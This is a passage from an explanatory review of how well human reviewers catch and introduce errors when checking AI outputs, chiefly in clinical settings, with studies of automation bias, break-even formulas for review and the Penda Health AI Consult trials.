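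Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants who had heard the murmur gave up right answers because they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. By the third block, participants were less confident in their own first answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. The advertised 96% may have encouraged this. The researchers call their explanation tentative because they had not designed the experiment to test it.

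In one study of 48 participants, only six (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed it becoming less reliable. Noticing a decline differs from catching a single error because people have to remember how often they have disagreed with the system and judge whether that is more than before. A doctor sees one patient at a time, but a hospital could count these disagreements automatically.

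The artificial set-up could have affected the result. The participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. They worked in a quiet room without the usual interruptions, which may have made the task easier than real practice. The AI's decline was unusually steep, and because the blocks always came in the same order, tiredness or practice could also have affected the results. Schlicker and colleagues can't separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures. But the mismatch can't fully explain the result, because the participants who answered first saw the same pictures and did no worse until they had read the advice.

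### Experience helps, but how much?

An earlier experiment in radiology produced lower catch rates. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how likely cancer is, with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

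The inexperienced readers replaced a wrong suggestion with the right answer about 20% of the time (their catch rate) and departed from a right suggestion about 20% of the time (their false override rate). By this measure, they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. The measure is a little unfair to them, since a reader could see that a suggestion was wrong and still choose another wrong category. The very experienced readers caught more than twice as many errors with a slightly lower false override rate, so they were better able to tell which suggestions were wrong and weren't just rejecting more of them.

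Even so, the readers missed more than half of the AI's errors. As Sánchez points out, that figure does not carry over to ordinary screening, because the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. The theory suggests that so many errors should have made the readers more suspicious than usual, but they may also have tried less hard because nothing was at stake.

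Other studies also find that experience helps, but they differ on how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable dropped from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast scans with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Junior trainees recommended the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was about right and in 45% when it was badly wrong. Senior trainees scored about 90% either way. Each group had only ten trainees, the cases were invented,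 and some of the wrong estimates were off by as much as 80 percentage points, which a senior trainee might be expected to notice.

A missing alarm may be harder to deal with than a false one. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's help. This is an error of omission, like the unmentioned drug interaction in the clinic example. The test set contained far more AI errors than usual, and ten readers is a small sample.

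Some results are more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than a quarter of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. Their answer changed in only 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of those, they replaced a wrong judgment with the AI's correct one. In the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, they dropped a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. The share of wrong advice they followed must be higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right.

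The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Those four all used experts on tasks that resembled their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that automation bias may occur partly because people have no reason to check. This can't be the only cause, since Schlicker's participants had medical training and a task close to their work, and many still deferred to the model. But the difference between the two groups of studies is a good reason not to apply a catch rate from online workers to a hospital.

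### Rejecting good advice

Rejecting a model's correct answers gets less attention than accepting its wrong ones. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right nine times out of ten but participants were right only 81% of the time, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers. The share they rejected, f, would be nearly 10% if they missed every one of the AI's errors and about 21% if they caught them all. The actual value was somewhere in that range, for a system advertised as 96% accurate.

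Kahn and colleagues argue that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 young people with some university education in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the figures were about 18% and 8% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The cadets' training may explain the gap, though the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

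Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. They counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. The number of trials they analysed roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with algorithmic advice, including those where the participant already agreed with it. If they did include those rounds, someone who picked the right answer and kept it after the algorithm gave the same one would count as having rejected correct advice. They acknowledge that their measure is narrow, and that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the algorithm.

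People can dislike a machine's advice and still fail to correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, others that an AI had. The mark was too harsh in one version, where the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where it deserved 2. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark.

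When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair mark if the label said "AI", compared with 1.38 points if it named a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the label was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference. Teachers were therefore more willing to leave an unfairly low mark uncorrected if they thought a machine had given it, although the work and the error were the same. The experiment couldn't measure false overrides because it included no correct marks.

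There is only weak evidence for Goulas et al.'s view that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. The researchers asked for the teachers' opinions of the grader only after the teachers had given their own mark, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when it was harsh. At the end of the survey, the teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students. Whatever the reason, a reviewer's scepticism in a questionnaire is a poor guide to whether she will overrule the AI.

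In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice damaged doctors' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be how people treat advice when they are unsure.

### Does fluent text make it harder?

In most of these experiments the machine's output was a single word, a number or a mark on a scan, whereas generative models write whole paragraphs. An antibiotic recommendation might contain a diagnosis, a drug, a dose, a duration and a warning. Any of these could be wrong, or the draft could leave something out. If a doctor catches 80% of errors and a recommendation contains three, she will catch all three only about half the time, assuming that each is equally easy to spot.

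Fluent writing may also remove clues that help people catch errors. The online workers in Beck's experiment spotted swapped digits well but often missed figures that broke a rule they only half understood. A model that writes cleanly makes few slips like swapped digits, so a larger share of its errors will be the kind that is harder to spot. A clumsy sentence might make a doctor recheck the dose, but a wrong dose in a well-written paragraph looks much like a right one. In signal detection terms, s gets smaller. Confident wording could also raise her threshold for objecting, by making her feel she needs a better reason.

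Sánchez offers a related hypothesis about why text is hard to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but a doctor checking a diagnosis with a paragraph of reasoning behind it has to redo much of the reasoning. The model saves her little time if she redoes all of it, and she has to trust it for any part she skips.

A randomized trial provides direct evidence that wrong advice from a language model can harm physicians' reasoning. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups to work through six written cases. Both groups could consult advice from a language model, identified in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, as ChatGPT-4o. One group received the advice unaltered, while the other received advice into which the researchers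 had put clinically serious errors on three of the cases. The group given the errors reasoned less accurately, even though all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy and were free to ignore the advice.

A 20-hour course was not enough to protect these doctors. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also compared correct text with incorrect text, so it doesn't show whether the same errors would have done less harm in a terse list.

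Showing reviewers a model's reasoning may not help them catch its errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes an experiment in which physicians tried to diagnose blood diseases first without the model, then after seeing its answer, and finally after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are very imprecise, with a plausible range for the strength of the effect from about 7 to several thousand, so they support little more than the direction of the result. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which compares different formats of explanation, notes that earlier studies mostly examined whether a model's diagnosis was right and neglected how its explanations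 influence doctors.

Generated text can also change what the reviewer thinks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and the opinions it suggested influenced both what they wrote and what they believed. If something similar happens in a clinic, a doctor who reads a persuasive draft becomes a less independent check on it.

Sánchez searched four medical and scientific databases in July and August 2026 and found no study that had directly tested the effect of fluency. An experimenter could test it by writing the same wrong recommendation as a polished paragraph and as a bare line of text, then mixing both with correct recommendations in the same two styles. The results would show whether fluent prose lowers d, and whether it also lowers f by making people less inclined to object to anything.

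## Does a model with a reviewer do better than either alone?

A reviewer removes some errors and introduces others, so she helps only if she removes more than she introduces. With an error rate of p, a catch rate of d and a false override rate of f, she corrects p × d of all outputs and spoils (1 − p) × f. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

Collecting the terms in p gives a break-even error rate:

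p > f / (d + f)

Suppose a doctor catches 60% of wrong antibiotic drafts and spoils 2% of right ones. Her break-even rate is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. For 1,000 drafts, the results are:

| Error rate (p) | Wrong before review | Wrong drafts she corrects | Right drafts she spoils | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 3.2% | 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

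She is equally skilled in every row, but with the best model she more than doubles the number of wrong prescriptions.

In practice the reviewer might object less often as the model improved. The signal detection formula in the previous section implies that a reviewer who knew the error rate and set her threshold perfectly would never do harm on average. But with s at 1.5 and one draft in a hundred wrong, she would remove a net total of less than one error per 10,000 drafts, which would hardly justify her salary.

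### Severity, cost and different blind spots

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If each error the reviewer catches is K times as harmful as each one she introduces, the break-even rate falls to f / (Kd + f). With K at 20, the rate is about 0.17%, and the doctor in the bottom row does more good than harm. She prevents six overdoses but makes 20 needless switches to a second-choice drug. If she mostly corrects harmless wording and occasionally introduces a wrong dose, K is below 1 and review is harder to justify.

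The doctor's time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial documents, and the rule also fits the clinic. Review is worthwhile only if p is greater than r + t/L, where p is the error rate without review, r is the error rate that remains after review, t is the cost of reviewing one output and L is the loss from one error. In the top row, review cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.9%. If each review takes £5 of the doctor's time, review is worthwhile only if a wrong draft does more than about £450 of damage.

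In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates when to stop checking by considering only time and assuming that checkers never introduce errors. If an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking takes more time than it saves once the error rate falls below 0.85%. When the AI's error rate is above that threshold, a worker who checks optimally ends up with the same 0.85% error rate in the finished work however good the AI is, because she spends less time checking a better one. Reducing the AI's error rate from 10% to 2% would save her time without making the finished work more accurate.

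The rates d and f also depend on whether the reviewer knows things that the model doesn't. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares two combined language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches in management. The models judged 56 correctly and the experts 37. But the experts were right about 13 that the models got wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 69. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can therefore improve its results, if there is some way to tell when the reviewer is right.

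Review works better when errors cluster in recognisable cases. Suppose 8 of the 10 errors in the bottom row are among 100 patients with kidney disease. If the doctor reviews only those 100 drafts, she catches about 5 errors and introduces errors into about 2 correct drafts, which leaves 7 errors instead of 24.

### The better of the two, or just better than before?

Researchers judge a person and an AI working together by two standards. The stricter one requires the pair to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* calls this synergy, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls it complementarity. The looser standard, augmentation, requires the person to do better with the AI than without it. A minimal version for safety requires only that the person do no worse with the AI.

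A model with a reviewer should be compared with whichever of the two would otherwise decide alone. A company that could let a model mark hotel reviews as fake by itself should ask whether adding a person improves the results. If a hospital has to leave the decision to a doctor, it should ask whether the model helps her. People who confuse these questions cite the same trial as proof that AI helps doctors and as proof that doctors make the AI's results worse. Both can be true, because doctors using a model can do better than doctors alone but worse than the model alone.

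*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compiled the largest early body of evidence, 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

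The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, there was a gain (g = 0.19). That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

The result depended more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

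One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's error rate was 27% on both tasks, so the difference came from the share of its errors that participants corrected (d) and the share of its right answers that they rejected (f). To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, if they corrected 30% of its errors, they must also have rejected about 17% of its right answers. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that someone who is good at a task is probably also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits both results,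 though the experiments in the collection were not designed to test it.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, so we can learn little from these results about other ways of dividing the work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same papers and found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right. Experiments that gave such feedback had somewhat better combined results, but the evidence is tentative.

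Most of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 edition covers 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on 171 results, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 when the most unusual experiments are excluded. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

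### Doctors with chatbots

In 2024, a trial gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model while they worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better procedure would close that gap. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently of the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise both sets of diagnoses. Seventy US physicians used it on up to six cases. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone scored 87% according to the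 paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Its score was not reliably different from the assisted doctors' scores, but with only 30 AI answers, the trial could easily have missed a gap of a few points.

The cases and scoring were the same as in the 2024 trial, and the AI's own score was similar. This suggests that the new procedure helped doctors get more from a model that was no better. But more of these doctors had also used generative AI before. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

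When doctors answered first, the AI's advice lowered their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases. The AI was also less independent than intended, because these doctors had pasted in their own answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first.

A trial with a stronger model found a larger gap between doctors using the model and the model alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, difficult written cases and asked for up to three diagnoses. The right diagnosis was on the list 37.2% of the time when participants worked without AI, 57.5% when they saw GPT-5's suggestions, and 77.1% when GPT-5 worked alone. When a doctor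 was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor accepted the correction in only 85 of 178 cases. Bad advice did less harm, since only one doctor dropped a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to apply the break-even formula. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered 736 multiple-choice questions between them, then saw a language model's answers with citations and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

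The counts imply that the model was wrong 92 times. The doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those cases, so d was 34%. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the model was right, so f was 10%. The model's error rate was 12.5%, below the break-even rate of about 24% for these doctors. The doctors made 215 errors alone and 128 with the model, while the model alone would have made 92.

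But the model may have had an advantage on these questions, which came from existing test sets. On open-ended questions about cases published after its training, a version of the same system was wrong 38% of the time. If d and f stayed the same for those questions, review would reduce errors.

The citations helped doctors accept good advice but made bad advice harder to reject. When doctors had the right answer and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

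Outside medicine, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI assistance for people who check the paperwork in debt cases. On three of the legal requirements, assisted reviewers made 47% to 62% fewer errors than unaided ones. This is a large improvement over human review alone, but it doesn't show whether the software alone would have done better than the assisted reviewers.

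Some pairs meet the stricter standard. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, although people alone answered only 55.5% of questions correctly. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, apparently because some were good at drawing out useful answers and checking them. So adding a person doesn't always make a stronger model's results worse.

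For medicine as a whole, the evidence is still limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In the two that measured combined scores for diagnosis and management, the average gain over unaided clinicians was about five percentage points. The estimate for a new setting ranges from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

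### Combining answers without a reviewer

A doctor can contribute her knowledge without reviewing the model's answer. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written cases that doctors had already diagnosed on an online platform and had five language models diagnose them too. A program then combined the doctors' and models' ranked lists of diagnoses. It weighted each source by past accuracy and gave each diagnosis points equal to its source's weight divided by its rank on that source's list.

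Suppose a doctor has a weight of 1 and ranks lupus first, while a model has a weight of 1.2 and ranks vasculitis first and lupus second. Lupus gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points and vasculitis gets 1.2, so lupus comes first even though the model, the more accurate source, ranked vasculitis higher.

Adding one doctor improved every model's results, even though four of the five models beat the average doctor. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual doctor named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they usually made different mistakes, so a wrong answer rarely got enough points to win.

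This is good evidence for keeping doctors' knowledge in the process, but we can learn little from it about asking them to approve a model's drafts, because the doctors never saw the models' answers and so could not be misled by them. The five models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and doctors added least to the best model. Zöller and colleagues think their cases may leave out many of the simple ones that doctors see every day, so the gain in a clinic would probably be smaller.

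*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers directly with advice, using ten existing datasets on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their answer 80% of the time. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, people lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than they saved by resisting bad advice.

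In the alternative procedure, a person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides between the two. In simulations with the same data, this was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in roughly 20% to 50% of cases.

The procedure amounts to a majority vote between two people and a machine. If their errors are independent, the formula that Berger and colleagues give implies that the vote beats the AI alone only when

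(h / (1 − h))² > a / (1 − a)

where h is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's. Two people who are right 80% of the time improve on any AI that is less than about 94% accurate. For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 84%. Above those limits, they outvote the AI too often when it is right.

### Should the model decide alone?

The case for removing the reviewer is simple where the model is clearly stronger. If a hospital had used GPT-5's answers unchanged in the nephrology trial, about 20 more patients in every 100 would have had the right diagnosis on the list. A spoiled diagnosis harms a patient as much as a missed one, even if the press is less likely to report it. The case also gets stronger as models improve. Newer models have overtaken the ones used in these trials (GPT-4, GPT-5 and Llama 4), and a lower p makes it harder for any reviewer to break even.

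But a high score on written cases may not carry over to patients. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that such cases give tidy information about a single diagnosis, while real records are fragmented and noisy. They cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced.

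A model can also fail in ways that nobody has thought to test. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth including people who lower average accuracy if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains an error 500 times as harmful as a spoiled draft. If f is 2%, a doctor needs to catch only about one in 25 of those errors to justify her reviews. She could still fall short of that rate if the drafts with these errors look like all the others.

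Berger and colleagues give accountability as another reason to keep people involved, since a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer for a decision legally and morally. This is a reason to make someone responsible, but not necessarily to have a doctor approve each draft. A hospital could take responsibility for a system it has tested and chosen to run. If accountability does require a doctor's approval, the hospital should still find out how many errors the approvals add.

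The model may also get worse, or its patients may change. Reviewers are poor at detecting this, as Schlicker's heart-sound experiment showed. It is more reliable to check a sample of outputs carefully and count the errors. By the statistical rule Lijo applies, the clinic would need 92 randomly chosen drafts, all correct, to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the doctor's break-even rate of 3.2%. If missed errors are 20 times as bad as spoiled drafts, it would need about 1,800.

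The doctor who catches 60% of errors can't do this checking by reviewing drafts as usual, because she would miss many of the wrong ones. The clinic needs a more reliable answer to compare against, perhaps from two specialists who have not seen the draft. It also has to repeat the check whenever the model or the patients change. The doctor would save much of her time if she stopped reviewing each prescription, but the clinic would still need people who can work out the right dose without the model.

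## Why does the same tool give different results in practice?

Most of the experiments described so far showed someone a model's answer and recorded what they did with it. In a working clinic, the clinician may never ask for the answer, or may see it only after the patient has left for the pharmacy. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has let researchers study a tool called AI Consult. Penda used the same model throughout, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but changed much of what surrounded it. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for about three years and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. AI Consult sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o and shows her the model's comments. The officer writes the draft and the model criticises it, the reverse of the antibiotic clinic, but she still has to tell good advice from bad.

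### A button that officers could ignore

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, officers clicked a button during a visit to get several paragraphs of feedback. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had asked for this feedback. Use varied a lot between clinics, and by September officers were clicking the button in about 81% of consultations at one clinic and 41% at another.

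The advice was mostly good. It agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, and the panel found invented or inaccurate content in only 3.4%. Some of those errors came from local shorthand, such as when the model misread "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision. But in 917 visits (62%), the officers changed nothing in response to the advice.

The panel judged that 115 of the responses contained harmful recommendations. Officers fully adopted 25 of these and partly adopted 42, so 67 of the 115 (58%) had some effect on the final notes. Working out how often officers took helpful advice is harder, because it depends on which visits count as opportunities. The paper's text divides the visits like this:

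| What the panel found | Visits |
|---|---|
| No risk to the patient in the officer's notes, and none added | 803 |
| A risk in the notes, and the officer carried on regardless | 420 |
| A risk in the notes that the officer wholly or partly removed after the advice | 118 |
| Harmful advice from the model, whether or not the officer took it | 115 |
| A new risk that the officer introduced without any prompting | 13 |

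Officers therefore removed a risk in 118 of 538 visits, or 22%. A table in the paper gives 548 visits in which the risk remained, which would lower the figure to 18%, but that number includes the 115 visits with harmful advice and the 13 with new risks. Another complication is that the model gave explicitly helpful guidance in only 362 of the 420 visits where the officer carried on. Counting just those as missed opportunities raises the figure to 25%. (The abstract describes all 118 risks as "fully mitigated", but the results section says 67 fully and 51 partly.)

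On any of these counts, officers followed harmful advice more than twice as often as helpful advice. They rejected 42% of the harmful advice and 78% of the helpful advice, which seems worse than deciding at random.

But the two figures measure different things. An officer counted as taking helpful advice only if she changed something. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the 37 most serious harmful cases and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. She could "adopt" that advice by leaving the treatment unchanged. An officer who never read the feedback would score zero on helpful advice and quite high on harmful advice of this kind. So the gap may reflect inertia more than any attraction to bad advice. The harmful cases were also partly a matter of opinion, and a single evaluator had flagged 10 of the 37.

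The study had no comparison group, and officers may have clicked the button more often for difficult patients, so it can't show how much the tool improved care.

### Choosing when to interrupt

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it checked every visit automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the redesign. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A green tick means that the model flagged no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

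The designers had to decide when the model should check the notes. If it runs too early, it flags the absence of things the officer was about to write. Penda first ran the check when a patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and retracting it was awkward. The designers settled on running it when the officer finishes typing in an important box, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and clicks somewhere else.

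In testing, if a red alert appeared while an officer was writing her notes, acknowledging it counted as leaving the notes box. This triggered a check of the half-written notes, which could produce another red alert, and so on. The engineers had to stop acknowledgements from triggering checks.

The threshold for a red alert involves the same tradeoff as a reviewer's threshold for rejecting a draft. A low threshold catches more mistakes, but officers soon start dismissing the alerts. Penda adjusted the threshold by putting definitions and examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always triggered a red alert because so much of the diagnosis depends on them. At first, gaps in the patient's history did too. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far more documentation than officers normally did, so Penda relaxed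 the rule. That decision was about how much work a busy clinic could take on, so a better model would not have made it any easier.

Speed also mattered. After the launch, staff who sat in with officers saw that feedback often came too late because many simultaneous requests were slowing the system. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, judging that a quick answer was worth more than the extra ability of slower "reasoning" models. The green tick saved time too, because without it officers had waited to see whether an alert was coming.

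### After the coaching began

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other officers, the model ran in "shadow mode": it checked their notes and recorded its alerts but didn't show them. Penda could then compare the alerts that officers saw with those that were hidden. The study's abstract reports 39,849 visits, though the two groups in its main table add up to 39,579.

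At first the tool made little difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved, which Penda called "left in red". Managers looked at the alerts, found them generally sound, and in March began a campaign to get officers to act on them. Respected colleagues in each clinic gave weekly coaching. Managers told each officer how often she left visits in red and how she ranked against her peers. They also taught officers to write up each visit as it happened, because some had been doing so after the patient had collected the medicines. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% for officers who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% for the others.

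To see whether care had improved, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. These are the reductions in errors compared with the officers who didn't have it, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
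| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The published figures imply that, after the coaching began, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it. Treatment error rates were about 49% and 57%. These rates are very high, partly because the treatment score covers patient education and follow-up plans as well as drugs.

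Korom and colleagues take the larger effect in the second period as evidence that coaching helps. Coaching probably did help, but Penda had also spent the first month fixing the delays and adjusting the alerts, and officers had got used to the tool. The difference between the periods is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this big about one time in 14 for treatment errors and one time in five or six for diagnostic errors. The effect on tests was slightly smaller in the second period.

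Another concern is that the physicians saw only the notes. An officer whose manager ranks her on red alerts has a reason to write whatever turns them green, and a fuller note may earn a better rating even if the patient gets the same care. Some evidence suggests that the alerts tracked real problems. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. But an officer who treated a green tick as an all-clear would still have been wrong about treatment in about one green visit in three. For tests, the colours were unrelated to the physicians' ratings. The physicians also agreed only modestly with one another about which visits contained errors.

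Two deaths show that a correct warning can do little by itself. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the model produced several red alerts to recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. This was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear properly, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. The model also produced red alerts for a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, but that patient's officer was in the group without the tool, so the alerts went into a log she couldn't see. Reviewers judged that both deaths might have been preventable if the officers had seen the alerts and acted on them.

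### Better notes, but no proven gain for patients

The randomised trial of patient outcomes began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They recorded a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or specialist care, or suffered a safety problem such as death or a missed diagnosis.

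Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the best estimate is that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23% (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% cut to an 8% rise (0.55 to 1.08).

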